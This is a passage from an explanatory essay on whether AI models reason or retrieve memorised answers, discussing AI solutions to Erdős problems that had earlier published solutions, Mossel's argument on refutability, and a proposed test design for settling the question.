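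Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain that they had told GPT-5 to search the internet for existing solutions, and it gave them references. Weil, not the model, presented the results as new.

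Much of the confusion came from the word "open". Sawhney and Sellke explain that, in practice, it meant at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a published solution and failed to find one. Some solutions were very hard to find. One was a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, with most of the work behind it in an earlier paper in German. Another was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. So a problem can be called "open" for decades while its solution is available to any model trained on old journals.

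In a more troubling case, also from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a coding theory question they had been curious about for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof that the quantity they were interested in is at least $n/2$ (rounded down). They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon, but GPT-5 Pro brought up his paper when given a later version of the question in a new session. The exact match suggests that the model retrieved the proof. It could also have rediscovered it, if this is the natural way to prove the result, and the earlier wrong arguments fit that explanation slightly better.

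Earlier sources also turned up for other Erdős problems that AI had solved. At Christmas 2025, two enthusiasts posted an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 397 soon afterwards. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that this problem had been a question in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

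The best figures come from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems marked "open" and dealt with 13 of them. Eight turned out to have published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed new. A revision of the paper had already moved one problem out of the "new" group, and Google DeepMind (2026) later counted only four new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new proofs with old ones and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

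The count of new solutions can only go down as people search further, because a search can find an earlier paper but can't prove that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says of an AI proof that "it is impossible to disprove the possibility" of an earlier one, even though a skilled searcher had found none.

We can still estimate how likely it is that an earlier solution exists. Suppose that two in three obscure "open" problems that an AI system solves have a published solution, roughly the proportion that Feng and colleagues found. Suppose also that a careful search finds an existing solution nine times out of ten (this figure is invented). If the search finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists falls from 67% to 17%. For the famous problems that AI systems solved later in 2026, the chance was tiny to begin with, because so many specialists had looked for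 a solution.

Finding an earlier paper doesn't show how the model got its answer, either. The paper may not have been in the training data, or it may have been there without influencing the answer. In either case, the model could still have solved the problem itself, just as a person can solve a problem that someone else solved in 1977.

### Are claims of reasoning any easier to refute?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks that claims of reasoning, like claims of pattern-matching, are hard to refute. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) applies Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to refutation. When a company announces that its model has reasoned its way to a new result, outsiders can't check whether the result was in the training data.

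In a revised version, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), Mossel lists other obstacles. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. They often don't publish the conversation that led to the discovery, so it's unclear how much people contributed. They also rarely report failed attempts. Mossel asks for the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model itself and a complete transcript. The data matters most, but the major commercial developers don't publish it, with the exception of IBM for its Granite models.

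Mossel is right about claims of novelty, but outsiders can test some meanings of "this model reasons" without the training data. One is that the model will still answer correctly when someone changes a detail in a way that reverses the answer. Models without extended reasoning failed that test on about half of the altered riddles. Researchers can also look inside small models, as Nanda and colleagues did with the network that adds. Their claim that the network calculates would have been false if its circular code had turned out to be irrelevant to its answers.

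Opening the training data wouldn't be enough by itself, either. Mossel treats an answer as evidence of plagiarism if one can point to a near-duplicate in the data, and as evidence of reasoning if one can't. This test needs a rule for what counts as a near-duplicate, and the result depends on how strict the rule is, ranging from almost every answer being reasoning to almost every answer being plagiarism. The two categories also leave out interpolation and have no clear place for a model that applies a published method to a new problem. Mossel cites GSM-Symbolic, the test that changed the numbers in arithmetic problems, as showing that performance collapses, but the strongest models of the time lost little accuracy on it.

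### Who has to prove what?

Neither side can be refuted while the measure of similarity is vague and the training data isn't public, so each is tempted to assume its own view is right until someone disproves it. A critic might say that retrieval should be the default because it is the simpler explanation. That seems fair for the falling glass, where a stored answer is quite likely.

Retrieval isn't the simpler explanation for every problem. The more people have searched for a solution to a famous problem, the less plausible it is that the model retrieved one they had all overlooked. So the burden of proof depends on how likely a match was before anyone looked.

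Who can check also matters. A developer that says its model solved unseen problems can search the training data, while its critics can't. It is therefore reasonable to expect the developer to search for semantic duplicates as well as copied strings, and to report what it found. If it hasn't, outsiders should treat the problems as possibly, but not definitely, seen.

A critic who says that a model retrieved or interpolated an answer should produce the example if the data is open. If the data is closed, the critic can at least say what sort of example would count and which questions the model should get wrong because the data contains no such example. Coverage, as Chang, Park and colleagues define it, is a version of the claim that specifies both.

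Even when a critic finds a semantic duplicate in the training data, it may not fully explain the model's success. Suppose a puzzle about loading lorries needs an algorithm that the training data describes only for packing suitcases. To use that algorithm, the model has to recognise that the two problems have the same structure. When a person solves a puzzle this way, that recognition is a large part of what we admire.

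### Designing a fair test

A test that both sides could lose would need to avoid all of these problems. It could work like this for everyday questions:

1. Choose a model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, and keep a fixed copy of it without access to the web.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, write down the similarity measure and the level that counts as a match. The critics should choose it, since it is their claim, and it must not depend on the tested model's answers.
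3. Write new questions after the training data was collected.
4. Search all of the data, and sort the questions by whether they have a match and whether the match has the same answer.
5. Give the questions to people, and keep sets that people find equally hard.
6. Have both sides record which questions they expect the model to get wrong.
7. Ask each question several times, and publish every transcript, including the failures.

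Writing new questions keeps the test itself out of the training data, which matters because a question can spread quickly, as the car wash question did when it became famous within weeks. It is still necessary to search earlier data for a match, because a question written today can have the same solution as one from 2012. Choosing the questions before testing also stops anyone from reporting only the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses hard open mathematics problems that Bloom selected in advance.

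With the measure fixed, the three senses of pattern-matching make different predictions about questions with two possible answers:

| Closest training example | Retrieval | Interpolation | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match with the same answer | right | right | right |
| A match with a different answer | wrong | mostly wrong | right |
| No match, but familiar steps | a guess | worse the further away it is | about as good as with a match |

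To use invented numbers, suppose 200 questions each have a match in the earlier data with the same answer, and another 200 have no match. The critics predict that the model will score 90% on the first set and 60% on the second. If it scores 88% and 86%, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which would refute the predicted gap of 30. If it scores 90% and 60%, the defenders can't reply that the second set was harder, because people found the two sets equally hard.

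The result of a test like this applies only to the model tested, and the models with open data are much weaker than the best closed ones. For a closed model, the developer would have to search the training data itself or let an outside group do it. Mossel suggests instead comparing a model's answers on older and newer knowledge, which requires no access to the data. If a model proves theorems published before its training far more often than equally hard ones published afterwards, it probably relies on having seen the earlier ones. Equally hard theorems are difficult to find, though, since newer ones tend to build on more earlier work.

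Critics who lose such a test might say that the questions were close to the training data by some other measure. They could be right, but that would be a new claim, and they would have to state the measure and test it on new questions.
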